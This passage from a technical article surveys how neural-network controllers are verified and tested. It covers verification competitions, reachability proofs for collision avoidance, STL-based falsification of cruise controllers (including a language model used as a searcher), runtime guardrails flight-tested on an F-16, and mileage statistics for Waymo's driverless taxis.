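| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 tasks, and some of them allow just one pixel of a photograph to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes tasks that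 a basic method could prove easily.

Verifiers also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such results and nnenum 58. The winner had one, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hard-to-find counterexamples.

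There may be more errors than these. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on the input the tool supplies, but they will notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks. It may have a better method, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. A false proof on the transformer tasks would probably go unnoticed, because the designers had excluded tasks with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

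Rounding also causes difficulty because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. The organisers now run every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. The input must satisfy the precondition exactly, but a tool is not penalised if the output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less. This makes the scoring repeatable, although borderline results could still differ on other hardware.

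### From one decision to a flight

Each of these proofs covers only one pass through a network. An aircraft receives new advice every second, and each piece of advice affects where the aircraft is when the next one is given. Even if every network satisfied all ten ACAS Xu properties, that would not prove that two aircraft stay apart.

To prove something about a flight, a tool has to combine the network with a model of the physics. In reachability analysis, the tool starts from a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the advice the network could give anywhere in that set, calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats. Each round overestimates the set somewhat, and after many rounds it may include dangerous positions that the aircraft could never reach, in which case the tool has to return "unknown".

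Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report on four such tools and 12 benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. One of the benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The difference in height must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. After each piece of advice the pilot can choose among up to three accelerations. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, examined two fixed habits of choosing and reached the same results:

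| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The result in the second row depends on a small difference in the pilot's response. In one example, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, and from the first second the network advises the pilot to stop descending. If the pilot responds with the middle acceleration, 9.4 feet per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 103 feet before it widens again. With the same network and advice but the weakest acceleration, about 8 feet per second squared, the gap shrinks to 98 feet.

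No advice from the network could have prevented the violation in the last row, because even the hardest upward acceleration in the model leaves a vertical gap of less than 98 feet after two seconds. A violation here also doesn't mean a near-collision, which would require the aircraft to be within 500 feet of each other horizontally as well. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, and the check covers only the first ten seconds.

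The two proofs in the first row are also narrower than they look. The specification allows the pilot to choose differently every second, but the tools checked only fixed ways of choosing. In the model, the pilot responds at once and the intruder flies straight. At 19.5 feet per second, a two-second delay would reduce a 129-foot gap to 90 feet. TCAS allows for a five-second delay when it works out its advice.

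Timing assumptions changed the result in a simpler benchmark, in which a network has to swing a pendulum towards the upright position and keep it there. Three tools modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it met the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model continuous updates, and it found a violation under that assumption.

The networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons, but size is not the only obstacle to proof. No tool could prove the speed limit for a docking spacecraft over the full range of starting conditions. The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but CORA's set of possible states grew too large to be useful. Training can make a proof easier to find. For a robot steering around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training took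 sets of possible states into account.

### Probabilities in place of yes or no

A precondition needs firm limits, which sensor noise often lacks. Engineers usually describe the noise with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which large errors are rare but always possible. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe under such noise.

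Their method divides the input space into boxes. Linear bounds show that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and the rest remain undecided. Because the boxes don't overlap, their probabilities add up:

Σ P(safe boxes) ≤ P(safe output) ≤ 1 − Σ P(unsafe boxes).

If the safe boxes contain 97% of the probability and the unsafe ones 1%, the true probability of a safe output lies between 97% and 99%. To narrow the range, the program takes the most probable undecided box and runs the network on sample points inside it, mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. It then cuts the box along lines that separate the safe points from the unsafe ones as well as possible, and checks the pieces. It stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen limit. Li and colleagues tried the method on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, among other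 networks, and found it up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

Unlike an estimate from random tests, this range is guaranteed, but only if the real noise follows the assumed distribution. It also applies to only one decision at a time. Katz and colleagues point out that errors in a collision-avoidance system's estimate of the intruder's direction persist from one moment to the next. If the chance of a bad decision is one in 100, the chance of two in a row may therefore be much higher than one in 10,000.

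### What aviation regulators ask for

Christensen and colleagues summarise the current guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an April 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Under this guidance, developers should quantify how well a trained model will perform on new inputs. They should verify the model against its requirements, then verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. They also have to show that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, including in rare and extreme cases. EASA concedes that theoretical bounds on performance with new inputs are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

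These are objectives for approval and do not prescribe a method of proof. A third version, which EASA has put out for consultation, extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general. The US Federal Aviation Administration has published initial guidance, and a joint group of European and American standards bodies is preparing a standard, AS6983. Existing assurance methods have proved workable for a few learned components of moderate criticality, such as one that recognises runway signs, but they are not enough for components whose failure could be catastrophic.

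Christensen and colleagues propose a "safety net" for collision avoidance. The network is only a compressed copy of a table, so the table can serve as the full specification, and a computer can compare the two at every entry. Wherever the network's advice is wrong, the developers store the correct advice in a second, smaller lookup table. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The developers find and correct every disagreement before flight, whereas runtime assurance monitors a system in operation and switches to a fallback when the system nears a limit.

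They tested the idea on simplified horizontal and vertical systems:

| System | Networks | Table entries in total | Network correct | Size with safety net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

The developers trained and checked the networks on the same data. This would be a serious mistake for an image classifier, but it is reasonable here because the networks have to reproduce a finite table, and the training data included every entry.

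The combined system then agrees with the table at every entry, however poor the network is. A worse network only needs a larger lookup table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objectives on verification and on performance with new inputs, since none of the table's entries are new. But a real aircraft is almost never exactly at a table entry. The software rounds its position and speed to the nearest one, and the guarantee doesn't show that the rounded situation needs the same advice as the real one. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered the continuous regions between entries, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to conflict.

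The reported memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB that the real ACAS X would need, while their simplified tables are much smaller. Storing one byte of advice for every entry, without a network, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets in both cases. They estimate that more compact storage would bring the vertical system down to about 20 MiB. It is unclear whether the approach would save memory at full scale, since they put a full ACAS Xu table at around 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified horizontal table.

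Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice is good. That depends on the assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders used to calculate the table.

### Towards language models

Verification tools can now handle networks of about 100 million parameters on some tasks. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, one of the organisers of both competitions, proposes small open-weight language models as the next target. Some are no larger than VGG-16, but they are transformers, and the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

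The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026 suggest what such a proof might cover. One of them must recognise when a person asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark's designers draw a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its paraphrases. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The winning tool found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes across this classifier and a similar one for medical questions.

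The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A box can also contain points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be an input nobody could type. A paraphrase that the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box. For a model that writes text, someone would also have to state formally what makes an answer acceptable. A proof about a whole answer would have to follow the model token by token through hundreds of steps, as reachability analysis does for an aircraft.

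## A learned cruise controller and the search for inputs that break it

Closed-loop proofs still cover only small networks over short periods. Engineers more often test a complete machine by simulating it many times and searching for a run in which it fails. A convenient example is adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed the driver sets unless the car in front is too close.

MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control* documents a simulation of such a system. The controlled car starts at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a lead car travelling at 25. The set speed is 30 m/s, and the controller can command any acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s². The distance it must keep depends on its own speed:

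safe distance = 10 m + 1.4 s × own speed.

That is 38 metres at 20 m/s and 52 metres at 30 m/s.

### Two ways to build the controller

A model-predictive controller contains a simplified mathematical model of both cars. At every step, it predicts how they will move over a short period, works out the sequence of accelerations that would best meet its goals, and applies the first one. Engineers write the model and the goals, so they can inspect both.

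A cruise controller trained by reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the car's acceleration. During training, the network drives in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to favour choices that earned more reward. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built cruise controllers this way in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. The reward rose as the car approached the set speed and fell when it came closer than the safe distance to the vehicle ahead. Keeping that distance was therefore one term in the total reward, and nothing in the trained network enforces it.

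### A requirement with a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. The main safety requirement for the cruise controller is

always, from 0 to 50 seconds: gap ≥ safe distance.

STL robustness measures by how much a run satisfies a requirement, and it is negative if the run violates it. At any moment, the score for this requirement is the gap minus the safe distance. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

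In two hypothetical four-second runs where commands take effect at once, a poor controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then holds 24 m/s. The lead car keeps a steady 25 m/s in one run and slows by 1 m/s every second in the other.

| Time (s) | Safe distance (m) | Gap, lead car steady | Margin | Gap, lead car slowing | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 2.0 |
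| 1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 3.2 | 43.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 2.4 | 44.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 3.4 | 42.5 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | −3.6 |

The STL robustness is 2.0 for the run with the steady lead car and −3.6 for the other. The second run violates the requirement because the cars are 40 metres apart, which is too close at 24 m/s.

### The search loop

Falsification of a cyber-physical system is a search for an input signal that makes this number negative. Here the input is the lead car's acceleration over time. The tester describes it with a few numbers, such as one value for every five seconds, and a program repeats these steps:

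1. Propose an input signal.
2. Simulate the system with it.
3. Calculate the STL robustness of the run.
4. Stop if the number is below zero. Otherwise use the scores so far to propose a signal likely to score lower, until the budget runs out.

In the example, the robustness is 2.0 when the lead car holds a steady speed and 0.4 when it slows by 0.5 m/s every second. Harder braking appears to lower the robustness, so the program tries 1 m/s every second, gets −3.6 and stops. A pass-or-fail test would have returned "pass" for both of the first two signals, without indicating what to try next.

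The program needs only the input signal and the resulting run, so the same loop works for both a model-predictive controller and a neural network.

### Nine systems, four search algorithms

Song and colleagues studied how learned controllers compare with conventional ones, and whether falsification still works on the learned ones. They describe their benchmark as the first public one for industry-level systems with AI controllers. Its nine systems, from seven domains, are cruise control, lane keeping, parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each came with a conventional controller, and they trained learned ones for comparison.

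They sorted the requirements into five kinds, which look like this for cruise control:

| Kind | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Hard safety | The gap is never below the safe distance |
| Soft safety | The speed stays at or below the set speed; the size of any excess matters |
| Steady state | At some point the gap stays at least 0.2 m above the safe distance for 40 seconds |
| Resilience | Whenever that 0.2 m margin is lost, the car restores it within a second |
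| Liveness | The car reaches at least 1 m/s at some time |

The last one is there because a car that never moves off could satisfy the safety requirements.

They first ran every controller on 100 random input signals. The conventional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. In the other two, the steam condenser and the water tank, the learned controllers did better because the conventional ones briefly overshot their targets. But random signals were a weak test, since every system had at least one controller that never broke the hard safety requirement.

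They then tried four search algorithms, giving each 30 trials per controller and up to 300 simulations per trial. The algorithms differ in how they use earlier scores. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a worse signal to avoid getting stuck. These are the numbers of successful trials out of 30 for cruise control, where DDPG, TD3 and SAC are three methods of reinforcement learning:

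| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-predictive | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Learned with DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned with TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned with SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

All four controllers can violate the safe distance, but a team that used only SOAR would have found no violation in any of them. How easy a controller was to break also depended heavily on its training method. The TD3 controller was easier to break than the conventional one, and the DDPG controller was much harder to break.

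The ranking of the algorithms reversed between controllers for the same system. Nelder–Mead broke a learned fuel controller trained with the A2C method in all 30 trials, after about six simulations on average, while simulated annealing and SOAR never did. Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES never broke the conventional fuel controller, but simulated annealing did in 9 trials and SOAR in 11. Across the benchmark, every algorithm failed to break at least one controller that another algorithm broke.

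Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods fall short on AI-enabled systems. Their results support a more general conclusion, because the algorithms' results also differed on conventional controllers. Many of the cases where the algorithms found no failures are also ambiguous. In the chemical reactor, the four algorithms broke the conventional controller in 118 of 120 trials and the three learned controllers in none of 360. The learned controllers may be safer, or all four algorithms may have missed their faults.

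### What a failed search leaves open

A failed search can be misleading, as the results for the cruise controller trained with DDPG show. A team might reasonably have chosen CMA-ES to test it, because CMA-ES was the best algorithm against the model-predictive controller. But CMA-ES found no violations in 30 trials, or up to 9,000 simulations, while Nelder–Mead and simulated annealing each found a violation in one of their 30 trials.

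Those 9,000 simulations don't give a failure rate either, because they are not a random sample of what the system will encounter in use. A search algorithm chooses each signal based on the previous ones and may take most of them from one small region of the input space.

Sometimes the STL robustness score can't guide the search. A requirement about which gear a car is in can have the same robustness, say 0.5, for almost every input, because gears change in whole steps. Differences in scale can also distort the score. If a requirement combines road speed with engine speed, the raw numbers differ by a factor of a hundred or so, and the minimum may depend on only one of them. The input description can also exclude the dangerous signal. If the lead car's acceleration can change only every five seconds, the search can't generate a one-second burst of braking.

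Random testing has the opposite weakness, which is that it can miss rare failures. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested another cruise-control model, in which five cars in a line must keep their order for ten seconds. None of 2,000 random simulations violated this requirement, which is good evidence that fewer than about 0.15% of such random inputs do. Their search found a collision in all ten attempts, taking about 1.5 seconds on average. Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how often those inputs occur in practice, which neither result shows.

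ARCH-COMP, the annual competition that also compares closed-loop proofs, has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers check each reported violation, much as the organisers of the network-verification competition do. Even a confirmed violation only shows how the system behaves in simulation, so engineers still have to establish that the real machine would behave the same way.

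### Learning where the failures are

Later researchers tried to make better use of each simulation. Kundu and colleagues built FlexiFal, a tool that first learns an approximate model of the system, called a surrogate, and uses it to decide where to search.

One version of the tool uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input. The tool simulates random inputs, records the STL robustness of each run, and fits a tree to predict it. For a cruise controller, one path through the tree might have the conditions "the lead car brakes in the first five seconds" and "it brakes again after ten", and end in a predicted robustness of −1. The tool then simulates random inputs that meet both conditions. If none of them violates the requirement, it adds the new runs to its data and fits the tree again.

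The other version trains a neural network to imitate the system, then uses existing tools to find bad inputs to that network. It checks each of these inputs on the real simulation, because the imitation may be wrong.

The tree found violations in 33 of 37 test problems and the network in 14. The comparison favours the tree because the network version can't express 13 of the requirements. The network also found a violation in one problem where the tree ran out of time, but only in one of ten runs.

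The tree often needed many more simulations than other tools did. On one requirement for a line of five cars, it used about 170 on average, while a tool called FReaK, which uses a linear surrogate, needed three. But the tree was the only tool in the comparison to break a fuel-control requirement in the engine's power mode, and it took 21 simulations.

With a tree, finding further violations also takes few extra simulations. In a model of an F-16's ground-avoidance system, finding one crash took 400 simulations and finding 50 took 500. A developer is more likely to find the cause with 50 failing runs and the conditions they share than with a single run.

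Song and colleagues called for search methods designed for learned controllers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one such method, FalsifAI, as the first coverage-guided falsification method for systems with neural-network controllers. Its outer loop uses coverage over time to choose which signals to explore, and its inner loop searches near the promising ones for lower robustness. The STL requirement gives FalsifAI a better test oracle than the image-classifier tools had, but, as with those tools, it is unclear whether coverage leads towards faults.

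### A language model as the searcher

All these algorithms treat the input as a list of numbers. A person asked to make a car exceed a speed limit would know to press the accelerator without any trial runs. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether a language model could use this kind of knowledge.

One requirement is that a simulated car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and an STL robustness of 0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness of −0.21, which violates the requirement.

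The prompt contains the requirement as an STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts with their scores. For each attempt, it lists the output at several times and the moment that determined the score, such as "speed = 119.6 at 20 seconds". The language model proposes one new input, the program simulates it, and the loop continues. In this example, one model produced a violation on its first attempt. Its reasoning read: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

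Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, with ten runs for each. They compared it with the best tool for each requirement in the 2025 competition, which was FReaK in 20 cases. The language model came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. The table gives successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs:

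| Requirement | Language model | Best competition tool | Random inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car's speed at or below 120 for 20 seconds | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Five cars in a line all keep a minimum gap | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| Last two cars regularly keep a wide gap for five seconds | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet settles after each change of target | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
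| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it | 0 | 10 (2.4) | 3 (932.0) |
| Steam condenser's pressure stays within limits | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The averages leave out failed runs, so the language model's 58.6 in the third row doesn't show that it searched faster than the competition tool, which averaged 176.7. The language model also had a budget of only 100 simulations per run, to save money, while the other tools had 1,500. A larger budget might have raised its success rate. But the small budget doesn't explain the magnet results, where random inputs needed fewer than 40 simulations on average and the language model failed in nine runs out of ten.

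The names of the inputs seem to matter most. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. With the names and the formula added, it succeeded every time, in 1.4 simulations on average. These benchmarks have been public for years, so the model may also have seen them in training, and removing the names would have made them harder to recognize.

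Engineers can supply such knowledge by hand. Khandait and colleagues list the hints that the developers of the ATheNA tool wrote for every requirement in the 2026 competition after studying the models. The hint for the speed limit favours high throttle and low brake. A language model can save engineers that work when the inputs have meaningful names, but it has little information to use when the only input is a steam flow that varies between 3.99 and 4.01.

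A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. With gpt-5-mini, each step on the car model took 82 seconds on average. That isn't worthwhile when a simulation finishes in a second, but some industrial models take hours per run, so running fewer simulations could save a lot of time.

### Combining two controllers

Because the search cannot be exhaustive, a controller may still have faults when it goes into use. One response is to give the machine two controllers, much like the redundancy that car-safety standards recommend. Song and colleagues tried three ways of combining a conventional controller with a learned one. The first switches between them according to the situation, for example using one to recover from a disturbance and the other to hold steady. The second averages their commands, and the third picks a controller at random, either every 0.1 seconds or every second.

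They ran the same four search algorithms on the results. Adding up the algorithms gives 120 trials for each controller, and these are the numbers that ended in a violation:

| System | Conventional alone | Switching by situation | Averaging | Random, every 0.1 s | Random, every second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 21 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
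| Fuel control | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 |

Song and colleagues recommend switching between controllers by situation, which did best in most cases on their wider set of measures. Their searches don't support that preference on hard safety alone. In cruise control, switching by situation was the easiest combination to break, and the DDPG controller on its own failed in only two trials. Averaging the controllers' outputs looks better here, but it would be dangerous in a system where one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right.

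A combined controller also has faults of its own. Random switching every second made the fuel controller easier to break than the conventional controller alone.

### A guard that works in flight

In runtime assurance, the second controller takes over only when the system nears a limit. Suppose a monitor in the cruise-control example checks the margin once a second and brakes at 3 m/s² if the margin is below half a metre. With the lead car slowing by 1 m/s every second, the margin is 0.4 metres after two seconds, so the monitor brakes. A second later the gap is still 44 metres, but the car has slowed to 21 m/s and needs a gap of only 39.4 metres. The car never breaks the requirement, and the monitor's designer didn't have to understand the main controller.

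A fast aircraft can be above its minimum altitude but descending too steeply to pull up in time, so checking the present margin is not enough. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The system takes the lowest safety margin along the predicted path, much as STL robustness does for "always". It also requires the manoeuvre to end in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe.

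Guardrails uses the resulting number, m, to mix the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = exp(−β × max(0, m)).

The constant β sets how abruptly the backup takes over. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at m = 3, half at m = 0.7 and all of it at m = 0. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and regains it by turning away from the limit.

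In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the test pilot school at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, sometimes several at once. In one test, the aircraft stayed between the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, the pilot repeatedly rolled towards a forbidden area, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying along its edge.

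Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails capped the commanded g-force at 4, but the aircraft overshot because its real response was more complicated than the model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails sometimes intervened earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and no limit in the system prevented this.

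The VISTA can fly under the control of an AI pilot, but a determined human flew it in these tests, so they provide less evidence about learned controllers. Guardrails doesn't depend on where the commands come from, so in principle a learned controller should be no harder to restrain, though it might push against the limits in ways that the human pilot did not try.

The mathematical guarantee applies to the model Guardrails uses to make predictions. That model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and describes the aircraft's state with eight numbers. The small g-force violations show how a guarantee can fail when the model is wrong. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a larger margin or a more detailed model.

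The guarantee also assumes that those eight numbers, which Guardrails receives from another module on the aircraft, are correct. If the altitude reading were 300 feet too high, Guardrails could let the aircraft descend to 300 feet below the floor while its calculations showed no violation. One remedy is to build uncertainty into the requirement. In the 2025 talk *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Feng described a version of STL that checks a range of predicted values at a chosen confidence level. In a test on managing a city's services, a monitor of this kind missed 189 violations, compared with 267 for one using ordinary STL.

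The cruise-control monitor has the same weakness. If the radar overstated every gap by two metres, the monitor would calculate a margin of 2.4 metres at the two-second mark and leave the main controller in charge. A second later it would calculate 0.9 metres and still not brake, although the car would already be 1.1 metres too close.

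## Driverless taxis: simulation, road miles and the safety case

A cruise controller outputs one number, and its main safety requirement can be written in one line. A driverless taxi also has to recognise pedestrians, obey signs, predict what other drivers will do and find somewhere to stop, with nobody at the wheel to correct it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, it had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

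Nobody can write a complete specification for city driving or prove that a car meets one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three basic types of testing that Waymo relies on instead: simulation, closed courses and public roads.

### Turning a traffic situation into a test

A scenario describes a short piece of traffic: the road, the other road users and what each of them does. Many scenarios come from the logs of a company's own cars, which contain near misses and odd events, and others come from crash reports. Waymo (2023) reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and simulated its own software in them. Traffic law supplies both scenarios and a test oracle. For example, a car must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, so a run fails if the car drives past.

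Language models can now turn a crash report or a paragraph of the traffic code into a scenario that a simulator can run. They can also make mistakes, such as putting a car in the wrong lane, so someone has to check the scenario against the original text.

A program then varies the details. Suppose a taxi is travelling at 15 metres per second when another car pulls in ahead of it at 9. The gap shrinks by 6 metres every second until the taxi starts to brake. If g metres are left at that moment, the taxi must brake at 6²/(2g) m/s² or harder to avoid a collision. The table assumes that the taxi reacts in half a second, an attentive human driver reacts in one second, and neither can brake harder than 8 m/s². (All these numbers are invented.)

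| Gap when the car pulls in | Braking the taxi needs | Braking the human needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 9 m | 3.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| 7 m | 4.5 m/s² | 18 m/s², so they collide |
| 4 m | 18 m/s², so they collide | Collides before braking |

At 4 metres, the taxi and the human driver both hit the other car, but the taxi has slowed to about 4.5 m/s while the human is still travelling at 6 m/s. A useful score therefore includes the force of the impact as well as whether one occurred.

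The tester can search for the worst combination of gap and speed, as in the falsification of cruise controllers, or estimate a crash rate by sampling combinations as often as they occur in real traffic. The estimate needs good data on how often drivers cut in with a gap of 4 metres.

Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. In the simulated Chandler crashes, the software avoided every fatal crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Many fatal crashes start with speeding, drink or distraction, so the perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. The 82% is a better measure of how well the software avoids crashes that other people start.

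### Where simulation departs from the road

Replaying a log is the easiest kind of simulation, but it becomes unrealistic once the new software drives differently from the old. If the taxi now brakes earlier, the recorded car behind it continues at its recorded speed and hits the taxi. To avoid such false crashes, engineers replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react. The result then depends on how well the simulated road users imitate real ones.

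Sensors are also difficult to simulate. A simulator can feed the planning software a list of objects and positions directly, which is fast but leaves perception untested. Or it can generate the camera images and laser measurements themselves, but then it has to reproduce wet asphalt, glare and dirty lenses accurately enough for a neural network, which may respond to details that a person would never notice.

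Fremont, Kim and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe cases on a closed track with a real car and a dummy. About six in ten of the track runs based on unsafe simulations were also unsafe, compared with fewer than one in ten of those based on safe simulations. Simulation is therefore a good way to choose track tests. It is much weaker evidence that a car is safe, because the experiment involved one car and few runs, and because even a small share of missed dangers matters when a fleet drives millions of miles.

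### How many miles would be enough

Road driving avoids the simulation gap because it samples real traffic, but deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers had made this kind of argument almost 25 years earlier.

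If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = exp(−r × n).

Setting this to 5% gives r × n = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Matching that rate requires

n = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

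without a single death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would be far harder. That takes about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, and at the human rate they would take 8.8 billion miles to occur.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes. The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. A Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles per hour hit a line of vehicles at a red light. The law firm Hastings and Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics* lists an empty Waymo among them. In September 2025 a motorcyclist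 died in Tempe, Arizona, in a crash involving a Waymo and a second car, whose driver fled, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*. A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* matches the time and place. In that account, the motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn.

Neither account blames the driverless car, but excluding such crashes would be unfair unless the human figures excluded them too. The distance needed to show that the cars match the human death rate rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one and about 578 million with two.

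The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a count of crashes involving Waymo cars. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars. A company that counts every fatal crash involving its fleet needs a human rate per vehicle involved. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in four of Waymo's urban areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were Waymo's only fatal ones, the upper bound on its rate would be 6.3/271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. This is slightly above the human rate, so the data don't show that Waymo's rate is lower. The comparison is rough because the human figures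 end in 2024 and leave out Atlanta, but Waymo also judges that it has too few miles for a significant result and publishes no separate fatality rate.

### What the crash record supports

Injuries are common enough to compare. These are Waymo's figures through June 2026:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
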